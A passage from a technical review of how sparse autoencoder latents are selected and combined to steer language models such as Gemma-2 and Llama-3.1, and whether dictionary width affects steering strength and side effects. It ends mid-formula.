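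## The case that choosing and combining latents matters more than the dictionary

Wang and colleagues found that steering scores rose for all five SAE designs they tested when they kept only latents with a large effect on the model's predictions. Some researchers conclude that the choice of latents matters more than the dictionary's width or training method. On this view, a dictionary with eleven San Francisco latents can steer as well as one with a single San Francisco latent, if the user finds the latents that work and combines them when one is not enough.

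### Good detectors can steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with other ways of controlling Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, they steered the model's responses to ten instructions at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the other five. (Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.) These are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B, on the scale from 0 to 2:

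| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

For the bottom row, Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score across all four layers from 0.70 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did not improve steering, where the average score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

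*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation that distinguishes latents that mainly respond to the model's input from latents that mainly affect its output. To measure both roles, the paper first finds the 20 tokens that would score highest if the model converted a latent's decoder direction straight into next-token scores, skipping the remaining layers. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

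The output score measures whether steering actually promotes the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add ten times the largest latent value on that prompt to the chosen latent. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the output score is

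$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p \;\Big|_{\text{steered}} - \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p \;\Big|_{\text{unsteered}}$$

On a neutral prompt the unsteered part is close to zero, so one run of the model per latent is enough.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One, at layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. Steering with it moderately has no visible effect, and steering strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

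Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with 16 thousand latents. High input scores were common in the first half of each model, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

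### How much the output score improves steering

Without filtering, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list of 20. Dropping latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1 to 1.4, while dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success both use the latent's list.

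AxBench provides a more independent test, since its grading does not use that list. Arad and colleagues ran it on the same two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| SAE latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues scored them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues scored them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

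Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with those from the original benchmark. But their unfiltered scores were already much higher than the benchmark's, perhaps because they sampled different instructions and used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge. The strictest filter raised their average unfiltered score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31, which is still a useful gain for a test that takes so little compute.

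The filter also removes concepts, because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent. The filtered SAE average therefore covers only concepts that SAEs steer towards well, while the scores for prompting and LoRA still cover every concept. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a second latent to try when the first one fails. A dictionary that splits concepts might offer one, but Arad and colleagues did not test several latents for the same concept.

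A high output score also doesn't guarantee that a latent covers a whole concept. The score depends on the probability of a single token, so a latent that promotes only "hair" can have a nearly perfect score. A latent for a concept that appears in text in hundreds of ways, such as deception, might score badly even if it steers well.

### Matching latents to topics

Jørgensen and Hansen choose latents using text that people have already labelled. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and the method looks for the latent whose firing best matches each tag:

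1. Record the share of tokens in each post on which the latent fires.
2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share is above a threshold. Try thresholds from 5 to 95 per cent and keep the best.
3. Score the predictions with a version of F1.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

Since F1 penalises misses, in principle it filters out fragments of a split concept. Jørgensen and Hansen calibrate it so that scores for common and rare tags are comparable. Let $r$ be the share of tagged posts that the latent catches and $\phi$ the share of other posts that it wrongly flags. If $\pi_0$ is an assumed frequency for every tag, their score is equivalent to

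$$F_1^c = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \dfrac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\phi}$$

They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies $\phi$ by 999. Some invented latents show the effect:

| Latent | Tagged posts caught, $r$ | Other posts flagged, $\phi$ | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole concept, no false alarms | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Whole concept, a few false alarms | 100% | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| One fifth of the concept, no false alarms | 20% | 0 | 0.33 |
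| Whole concept, more false alarms | 100% | 1% | 0.17 |

The filter ranks a fragment that covers a fifth of the concept below a clean latent for the whole concept, but above a broad latent that also fires on one in a hundred posts without the concept. It therefore removes fragments only when the dictionary also has a broad latent with very few false alarms.

The method also misses the kind of gap that absorption causes. A baseball latent that doesn't fire on the word "pitcher" can still fire on enough other tokens to identify a post about baseball. The method tests whether a latent covers the posts about a topic, not whether it fires on every word that expresses the topic. This may be the more relevant test for adding a topic to a text.

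### Near LoRA, but below prompting

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the method on Gemma-2-9B with tags from eleven Stack Exchange sites, using SAEs with 131 thousand latents at layers 17 and 32. For several sites, average AxBench scores about equaled the LoRA scores from the original benchmark. Random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored roughly as badly as Wu and colleagues had found. The selected latents came from SAEs with an L0 of only 10 or 11, and less sparse SAEs did about as well. At least some latents in wide, very sparse dictionaries therefore steer well, even though letter latents had the most gaps in dictionaries of this kind.

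Prompting still scored higher overall. The selected latents nearly matched it on the concept grade, so most of the remaining difference lies in fluency and in following the instruction. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a China latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, which makes the overall score 0. Steering with an alcohol latent earned an overall score of 1.5 when they asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly.

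The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because the LoRA scores come from other layers and from Neuronpedia concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Short tags may be easier targets, since prompting also scored higher with them. Because the method keeps only the 50 best pairs, its scores show how well a dictionary steers towards its best-represented topics. Reassuringly, the method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used to tune it.

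The study did not vary width, so it cannot show whether good selection makes width unimportant. It does suggest that good selection is not enough with every dictionary, because the same method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs from a different collection. However, the cause could be the model rather than its SAEs.

### Can activations identify the latents that steer?

Jørgensen and Hansen's results fell only modestly when they removed the output score from their method. This surprised them, because the remaining steps depend only on when a latent fires, not on its effect. The result also seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing better detectors did not help.

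Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show mathematically why firing patterns are not enough in general. Ordinary text shows how the model's output changes along the directions in which its activations naturally vary. A steering vector can push the activation in a direction outside that range. Two models could then behave identically on all the observed text but respond in opposite ways to the push. What a user needs is the effect of the edit itself. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the edit and $F$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the average effect of a small edit is

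$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ shows how the output responds to a small change in any direction, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, but those also suggest that activations are a poor guide to a latent's effect on the output. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where ablation had any effect. A linear probe fitted to the activations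 was right in 17 to 35 per cent.

None of this rules out Jørgensen and Hansen's result. Guo and colleagues prove that a latent's firing pattern does not determine its effect, but the two may still match for some latents. A latent that fires throughout posts about baseball, and rarely elsewhere, may write a direction that later layers use to stay on that topic. Testing the effect directly is safer, and doing so with the output score or a gradient takes little compute. *Look Before You Steer* looks for a predictor in the decoder alone. It uses decoder crowding, which is how similar a latent's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours.

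### Adding split latents back together

Selection alone may not be enough if every latent for a concept is a fragment. A user can then add several of them, in the hope that what they have in common adds up and their differences partly cancel. Suppose that an SAE has split a concept into $n$ latents, and that each decoder direction consists of a shared part and a private part:

$$d_i = \sqrt{c}\; s + \sqrt{1-c}\; p_i$$

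Here $s$ is the direction of the broad concept and $p_i$ is the direction specific to latent $i$. All of these are unit vectors, and the $p_i$ are orthogonal to $s$ and to each other. Any two latents therefore have a cosine similarity of $c$, and each has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{c}$ with the broad concept.

Adding all $n$ directions gives $n\sqrt{c}$ of the shared part. The private parts add up more slowly, to a total length of $\sqrt{n(1-c)}$, because they point in different directions. The sum's similarity with the broad concept is therefore

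$$\cos(d_1 + \dots + d_n,\; s) = \sqrt{\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

For $c = 0.36$, this gives:

| Latents added | Similarity with the broad concept | Push needed for one unit of the concept | Unwanted push that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.42 |

Steering with ten latents together takes about a third less push than steering with one, and produces about a third as much unwanted push. The unwanted push is also spread over ten components, each specific to one latent, so no component receives more than a tenth of what it would get from steering with its latent alone. In this model, splitting does little lasting damage to steering because the user can largely undo it by adding the latents together. This applies to adding a concept. Removing a concept by suppressing several latents together also depends on when those latents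 fire.

The assumption that the parts the latents don't share are at right angles is a simplification. Latents for parts of San Francisco might all contain some tourism, and adding them would then strengthen tourism as well as San Francisco. Suppose that, of the 0.36 similarity between latents, 0.25 comes from the wanted concept and 0.11 from another shared concept. One latent then has a similarity of 0.50 with the wanted concept, and the sum of ten has 0.77, but adding more latents can never raise the similarity above 0.83.

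Steering also depends on choosing the right latents. If five good latents together have a similarity of 0.86 with the concept, adding thirteen unrelated latents at the same strength lowers it to just under 0.60, which is no better than using one good latent.

### Selecting neighbours

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover fragments that ordinary selection misses. They start from methods that compare a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences. These methods score each latent by how much it differs between the two sets and keep the $k$ highest-scoring latents. The steering vector adds the decoder directions of latents associated with the target and subtracts those of the others, each weighted by the latent's average value.

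To check whether the ranking picks the best combination, Liu and colleagues set $k$ to 100, kept the top 50 latents and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking. They did this 32 times, and some of the random sets steered better than the original top 100. This is weak evidence that the ranking is imperfect, because a few of 32 random sets may come out ahead by luck. When they increased $k$ from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell, which is clearer evidence that lower-ranked latents can do harm.

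Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), keeps $k$ the same but fills some of the places differently:

1. Take the top $2k$ latents as a pool.
2. Go down the ranking from the top and add each latent to a core set.
3. For each core latent, also select the latents in the pool whose directions are most similar to its own. Stop when the core latents and their neighbours together number $k$.
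4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity with any core latent.

A neighbour with a similarity of 0.2 therefore gets a fifth of its usual weight.

Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four selection methods and tested them on three tasks: making text less toxic, making film reviews more positive, and getting the model to answer from a supplied passage instead of from memory. They used an SAE with 131 thousand latents for Llama-2-7B and one with 65 thousand for Gemma-2-2B. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons and fluency hardly changed, but the median gain was about 1.6 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B.

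The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, came on detoxifying Llama-2-7B with a method that ranks latents by differences in their average values. This result deserves the most caution because Liu and colleagues report that the method's unusually high success on this task came from the model collapsing into meaningless text, which a toxicity detector classifies as harmless. They limited $k$ to 100 in the main comparison because larger sets visibly damaged the text. The largest gain on Gemma-2-2B was 4.2 points, also in detoxification, and no other gain on that model reached 2 points.

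All these methods need labelled examples, which a user could instead use to build a steering vector without an SAE. Subtracting the average activation of one set of examples from that of the other did worse than every SAE method on sentiment and detoxification. On the task with supplied passages, it reached 60.3 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, slightly above the best SAE method with NIFS. Selecting latents is therefore often worthwhile when labels are available, but not always.

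### Is splitting the reason neighbours help?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to feature splitting. To test the role of similarity, they replaced the neighbours with random latents from the pool in the detoxification task on Gemma-2-2B. This did worse than ordinary selection with all four methods, as did using the core latents alone or selecting ten times as many latents. NIFS beat ordinary selection by 1.0 to 1.7 points. Similarity to the core latents therefore seems to matter, not just the number of latents.

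But similar directions need not be fragments of one concept. Any latent that shares a useful component with the core latents could help, whether or not a narrower dictionary has a single latent for both. Some of the neighbours that Liu and colleagues list do look like fragments. A latent for strong anger has neighbours for profanity and for strong negative reactions, with similarities of about 0.2. Higher similarities often join latents with no obvious connection:

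| Core latent | Neighbour | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Differing values in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.54 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation that marks pauses or changes in tone | 0.44 |
| Differing values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.20 |

The automatic descriptions do not support the idea that the most similar neighbours are pieces of the same concept, though the descriptions may be wrong or may miss something these latents have in common. A direct test would take a concept that has one latent in a narrow dictionary and several in a wide one, then steer with the original latent, with each fragment and with the sum of the fragments. Liu and colleagues could not make this comparison because they used only one dictionary per model.

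### When one latent beats many

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that steering with fewer latents can work better. They gave models a passage whose answer contradicted what the model had memorised. They kept only the questions where the model ignored the passage, then tried to steer it to follow the passage. The usual method ranks latents by how well their values predict whether the model follows the passage, and steers with all the selected ones together, which can be more than 50 in a single layer.

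Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with each of the selected latents separately on 200 questions. Most latents had little effect, but at layers 30 and 31 some single latents corrected more answers than the whole set did. At layer 30, the most effective latent was fairly low in the ranking. These results fit the calculation that too many unrelated latents can cancel the benefit of combining the good ones.

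However, the comparison varies more than the number of latents. The single latents received twice their largest recorded value, while the whole-set method uses a different strength and also subtracts latents linked to the unwanted behaviour. Picking the best of many latents on the same 200 questions also favours those that did well on them by chance.

Nor do Zhang and colleagues recommend using only one latent. They recorded which latents in the same and later layers rose most when they steered with each one, and favoured latents that many others raised. They then used the steering effects of these latents to choose a key layer, and steered there and in the layers before it. For one of their two sets of questions, Macnoise, this left eight latents in Gemma-2-9B, which together did better than any of the eight alone. For the other, NQ-Swap, it left eleven. The results for Gemma-2-9B, in per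 cent, were:

| Steering | NQ-Swap: conflicts resolved | Macnoise: conflicts resolved | NQ-Swap: other questions still right | Macnoise: other questions still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| All selected latents | 69.5 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 95.3 |
| Eight or eleven key latents | 79.3 | 75.8 | 99.2 | 95.5 |

The smaller sets resolved more conflicts and, on NQ-Swap, harmed performance far less on questions where the passage and the model's memory agreed. When Zhang and colleagues steered every token instead of only the last one in the prompt, the larger sets reduced the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 69.6 to 23.0 per cent and made the model produce fragments of web addresses. The smaller sets reduced it to 60.1 or 67.1 per cent.

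Part of the improvement came from choosing different layers. The larger sets covered layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, while the eight Macnoise latents lay in layers 24 to 28. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger set's weak Macnoise result to a poor choice of layers. The gains were smaller on two Llama models, between 2 and 8 points, and the layers differed there too.

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that similar latents can help but adding many more does not. Zhang and colleagues also found that the latents most similar to their main one, in neighbouring layers, tended to steer well. But those latents belong to separate SAEs, so they cannot be the result of one dictionary splitting a feature. All the SAEs in the study had 131 thousand latents, so the results don't show whether a narrower dictionary would have a single latent that could steer as well as the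 eight do together.

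## Does changing the width alone change steering?

Studies of how to select latents have mostly used one dictionary per model, so they can't show what width does. Isolating its effect requires keeping the model and layer the same and changing only the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues did this with their letter-swapping edits, but each edit both removed one letter and added another. Three later studies add one latent's direction at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret.

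### The same push at two widths

*Look Before You Steer* compares how large a push latents need in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16 thousand and 65 thousand latents, both for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's chat version. The target behaviour is refusal. The researchers added each latent's direction at eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, while the model answered 100 harmful requests. If $B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of requests that the model refuses when they push by $\alpha$ along latent $f$, the required push is

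$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

A latent that doesn't raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at any strength counts as a miss. The two dictionaries gave almost identical results:

| | 16 thousand latents | 65 thousand latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents tested | 100 | 100 |
| Misses | 12 | 11 |
| Mean push among the rest | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Median push among the rest | 3 | 3 |
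| Average similarity to the 50 nearest neighbours | 0.194 | 0.323 |
| Average similarity to the single nearest neighbour | 0.392 | 0.547 |

This rules out a large change in strength for the latents tested, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. With 100 latents per dictionary, the difference in miss rates has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The tested strengths were also widely spaced, so a latent that needed 2.1 would count as needing 3. In the narrower dictionary, 87 of the 88 successful latents were recorded as needing 2, 3 or 5. The exact match between the two means is therefore partly luck. A more demanding target might also reveal a difference between the dictionaries. In the wider one, misses rose from 11 to 30 per cent when success required a 20-point increase in refusals.

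The way they selected latents is a bigger limitation. In each dictionary, they ranked all latents by how much more often they fire on harmful requests than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then discarded those whose directions barely changed the model's predictions, and tested 100 of the rest. The ranking counts the prompts on which a latent fires at least once, so a latent that responds to many kinds of harmful request outranks one that responds only to questions about poison. If the wider dictionary had split a broad latent into narrower ones, most of these would probably have ranked too low to be tested.

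The wider dictionary also had more candidates for the same 100 places. If steering quality followed the same bell curve in both dictionaries and the selection picked exactly the best 100 latents, these would be the top 0.6 per cent of the narrower dictionary and the top 0.15 per cent of the wider one. The wider dictionary's group would then be better on average by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a tie between the two groups would mean that its typical latent was worse by about that amount. The actual selection was much less exact, so any hidden difference is probably smaller. For a user who also selects latents carefully, the tie may matter more than the average over the whole dictionary.

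The comparison shows little about how many kinds of harm the steering affects, because a 10-point increase requires only ten more refusals out of 100, and all ten could concern the same kind. The researchers left side effects to later work. They also excluded answers that had collapsed into repetition or nonsense, about 24 per cent of the outputs at this layer, so the required push doesn't reflect how often a latent breaks the text.

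### Side effects at 32 and 128 thousand latents

Duan compared the side effects of steering Llama-3.1-8B with Top-K dictionaries of 32 thousand and 128 thousand latents from the public Llama Scope collection. Duan sampled 300 latents from each dictionary, excluding only those that almost never or almost always fire, which avoids the selection problem in the refusal study. Duan steered by adding one copy of a latent's decoder vector at layer 16, on the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

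Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the model's next-token scores in context $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ the average change over all $N$ contexts. The stability of latent $f$ is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\big|$$

It equals 1 if steering always moves the scores along the same line. For collateral spread, Duan used a second SAE at layer 20 and watched a fixed panel of its frequently active latents. If $n_i$ is the number of panel latents whose values change by more than 0.05 in context $i$, collateral spread per unit of effect is

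$$\tilde{C}_f = \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta\ell_i \rVert_2}$$

The main aim was to predict these measures before steering. Duan fitted a regression to facts about each latent, such as its decoder crowding, which other latents it fires with, and which tokens its direction favours if the remaining layers are skipped. The predictions beat two simple baselines at both widths:

| Rank correlation between predicted and measured values | 32 thousand latents | 128 thousand latents |
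|---|---|---|
| Average gain over predicting from firing frequency | 0.451 | 0.420 |
| Average gain over predicting from activation size | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Absolute stability, after adjusting for effect size | 0.290 | 0.361 |
| Signed stability, after adjusting for effect size | 0.366 | 0.402 |

The gains in the upper two rows are averages over eight measures of steering behaviour. A gain shrinks when the baseline improves, so the smaller gains in the wider dictionary do not necessarily mean that its side effects were harder to predict. Signed stability in the bottom row penalises effects that reverse direction, while absolute stability ignores the sign. After adjusting for the size of the effect, Duan predicted both slightly better in the wider dictionary.

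Using the predictions to choose latents worked less reliably in the dictionary of 128 thousand latents. Duan took latents held out from the regression, picked 25 predicted to steer cleanly and 25 predicted to be messy, and steered with them in new passages. In the dictionary of 32 thousand latents, the clean group had 26 per cent less collateral per unit of effect. In the larger dictionary, the difference was 15 per cent, which could easily be chance with groups this small ($p = 0.09$).

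These tests also give the levels of stability and collateral at each width. Duan repeated the selection using only decoder geometry and using only the tokens that a direction favours, so there are six groups to compare:

| Facts used to choose latents | Predicted group | Stability, 32 thousand | Stability, 128 thousand | Collateral, 32 thousand | Collateral, 128 thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
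| All except activation size | clean | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.209 | 0.248 |
| All except activation size | messy | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.293 |
| Decoder geometry | clean | 0.216 | 0.235 | 0.221 | 0.270 |
| Decoder geometry | messy | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| Favoured tokens | clean | 0.219 | 0.258 | 0.236 | 0.249 |
| Favoured tokens | messy | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.256 | 0.265 |

Stability is higher in the wider dictionary in all six rows, and collateral is higher in five, by an average of 12 and 7 per cent respectively. The six rows are not independent evidence, because the three selection methods draw on the same latents, and none of the groups is a random sample of its dictionary. Even so, finer latents seem to have slightly more consistent effects, as advocates of width would expect. But the corresponding groups in GPT-2 have stabilities of 0.54 to 0.61, so Llama's latents vary a good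 deal between contexts at either width.

The collateral figures are harder to compare. Duan changed the layer-20 SAE along with the layer-16 one, so the two columns are counts of movements in different latents. With a finer dictionary, one change in the model may appear as small movements in several latents, some above the 0.05 threshold and some below it. The 7 per cent increase could therefore come entirely from how movements are counted. Stability doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the model's next-token scores.

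The study also can't show whether width affects how strongly a latent must be steered. In Llama Scope, decoder vectors differ in length, so adding one copy of each changes the model's activations by different amounts. At both widths, the length of the decoder vector was the best single predictor of how much steering changed the next-token scores.

### Crowded latents need less push but disturb more

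Both studies found a role for decoder crowding. In *Look Before You Steer*, crowding is a latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Among latents that reached the refusal threshold, the more crowded ones usually needed a smaller push:

| Model and layer | Dictionary width | Rank correlation between crowding and required push |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16 thousand | −0.288 |
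| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65 thousand | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16 thousand | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16 thousand | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16 thousand | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131 thousand | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131 thousand | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32 thousand | about 0 |

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation is stronger in the wider dictionary, but with fewer than 90 latents in each, the difference could be chance. Crowding was a better guide there than a trial push at a strength of 1, whose effect on refusals correlated with the required push at −0.339. Still, crowding ranks latents only roughly. Given one latent that needed a push of at most 3 and another that needed more, choosing by crowding would identify the easier one about 61 per cent of the time in the narrower dictionary and 69 per cent in the wider one.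 The crowding measures barely helped predict the size of the push. In Qwen, crowded latents were more likely to miss the threshold altogether, the opposite of what the Gemma results would suggest.

Duan found that among 300 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary, steering with more crowded latents tended to disturb more latents in a later layer (correlation 0.466). Crowding was the best single predictor of the number of disturbed latents in GPT-2, but not in every model. In Pythia-70M, crowding alone could not predict this number at all.

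A short calculation can account for both findings. If two decoder directions have length one, pushing by $\alpha$ along $d_f$ changes the activation's component along a neighbour $d_g$ by

$$(x + \alpha d_f)^{\top} d_g - x^{\top} d_g = \alpha \cos(d_f, d_g)$$

If the neighbour's direction also promotes refusal, this extra movement helps to reach the target, so a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. If it promotes something else, the same movement is a side effect. A crowded latent has larger cosines with its neighbours and therefore more of both. Two invented latents show how the balance can change with the push:

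| | Average similarity to neighbours | Shift per neighbour at a push of 1 | Push needed to reach the target | Shift per neighbour at that push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded latent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Isolated latent | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |

The crowded latent moves its neighbours more at an equal push, but less at an equal effect on the target, because it needs less than half the push to produce that effect. Duan's experiment corresponds to the third column, and the refusal study's required pushes correspond to the fourth. Neither study measured the quantity in the last column, which matters most to someone who wants a particular amount of refusal with as little disturbance as possible.

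The results are hard to combine for other reasons too. Duan's correlation comes from randomly sampled latents in GPT-2, while the refusal study used selected latents in larger chat models. Duan also measured crowding with absolute similarities, which count opposite directions as neighbours. For Gemma-2-2B, which appears in both studies, Duan's data show only a weak link between crowding and disturbance. Predictions from a regression on crowding had a correlation of 0.17 with the disturbance count, compared with 0.43 in GPT-2.

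Crowding itself probably doesn't make steering easier either. The language model doesn't contain the dictionary, so deleting all of a latent's neighbours would remove its crowding without changing how adding its direction $d_f$ affects the text. Crowding is more likely a sign that the direction lies in a region where training placed many latents, perhaps because the model uses that region heavily.

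The two Gemma dictionaries needed the same push, although average crowding rose from 0.194 with 16 thousand latents to 0.323 with 65 thousand, a rise of more than twice the standard deviation within the narrower dictionary. If crowding itself reduced the required push, the wider dictionary should have needed a noticeably smaller one. Feature splitting would explain the result, because splitting a concept into several similar latents raises the crowding around it without changing what the direction does to the model. *Look Before You Steer* likewise concludes that what matters is how crowded a latent is relative to others in the same dictionary.

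It also seems to matter which neighbours a latent has. The researchers averaged the decoder directions of the selected latents to get an approximate refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered latents had an average similarity of 0.129 to this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents. They take this as evidence that steering recruits helpful neighbours. A simpler explanation is that the easily steered latents themselves point more towards refusal, so the latents near them do too.

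The formula also gives a reason to be cautious about side effects in wide dictionaries. For the same push, the average shift along each of the 50 nearest neighbours was about two-thirds larger in the dictionary with 65 thousand latents. If many of these neighbours are fragments of the intended concept, most of that shift may be harmless, and counting the latents that moved would overstate the wider dictionary's side effects.

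### Fewer live latents in Pythia-70M

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* changes the number of usable latents without changing the nominal width. It compares Top-K SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of the small model Pythia-70M, with and without an extra loss term that penalises the squared size of the weights. Because these SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one, the penalty in effect applies only to the encoder, and training can lower the loss by shrinking the encoder weights to zero for latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. At 40 active latents per token, all 16,384 latents stayed alive without the penalty, but only 1,699 with it.

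The researchers sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and had a language model describe what each one fires on. They then steered on three prompts with each latent that had a valid description, and had another language model judge whether the steered text was closer to the description than the unsteered text. The success rate was 6.3 per cent without the penalty (57 of 900 texts) and 13.0 per cent with it (72 of 555).

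Much of this difference comes from leaving out latents without valid descriptions. All 300 latents from the unpenalised SAE had valid descriptions, but 115 of the 300 from the penalised one did not, so the researchers did not steer with them. A user searching by description couldn't find those latents either. If the three texts that each would have produced are counted as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0 per cent (72 of 900). The remaining advantage of 1.7 percentage points could be due to chance, even before allowing for the dependence between texts from the same latent. Some of the 115 might steer well towards something that the language model failed to describe, so 8.0 per cent may be too low.

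A success rate per latent also doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. If the pessimistic rates held for all live latents, about 1,040 of the unpenalised SAE's latents would steer successfully, compared with about 140 of the penalised SAE's. Many of the 1,040 may duplicate one another, but some probably cover concepts that the smaller set lacks. The penalised SAE is therefore better for someone picking latents at random, but someone with a particular concept in mind might do better with the unpenalised one, if they can find the right latent. The penalised SAE's descriptions were slightly more useful for finding it. The correlation between how well a description predicted a latent's firing and how well the latent steered was 0.144 with the penalty and 0.060 without it.

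The researchers suggest that the penalty helps by removing redundant latents that would otherwise interfere with steering. But they steered by adding one decoder direction, and unused latents elsewhere in the dictionary cannot interfere with that. Removing them can only change which latents end up in a sample, unless the penalty also changes the directions of the remaining ones. The average similarity over all pairs of live latents was almost the same without the penalty (0.043) as with it (0.042).

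The researchers did not train the obvious control, an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents and no penalty, though they suspect it would learn much the same latents. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the result comes from the smaller number of latents, the penalty's effect on their directions, or both.

### Methods that barely depend on width

Some methods use an SAE in a way that leaves little for width to affect. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its classification of pictures. They amplified every active latent by the same factor $\gamma$, multiplied the resulting change by $\lambda$ and added it to the activation. If $e$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, as before, and $a = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the result before a final rescaling is

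$$x' = x + a \sum_i z_i\, d_i = x + a\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}) - a\,e$$

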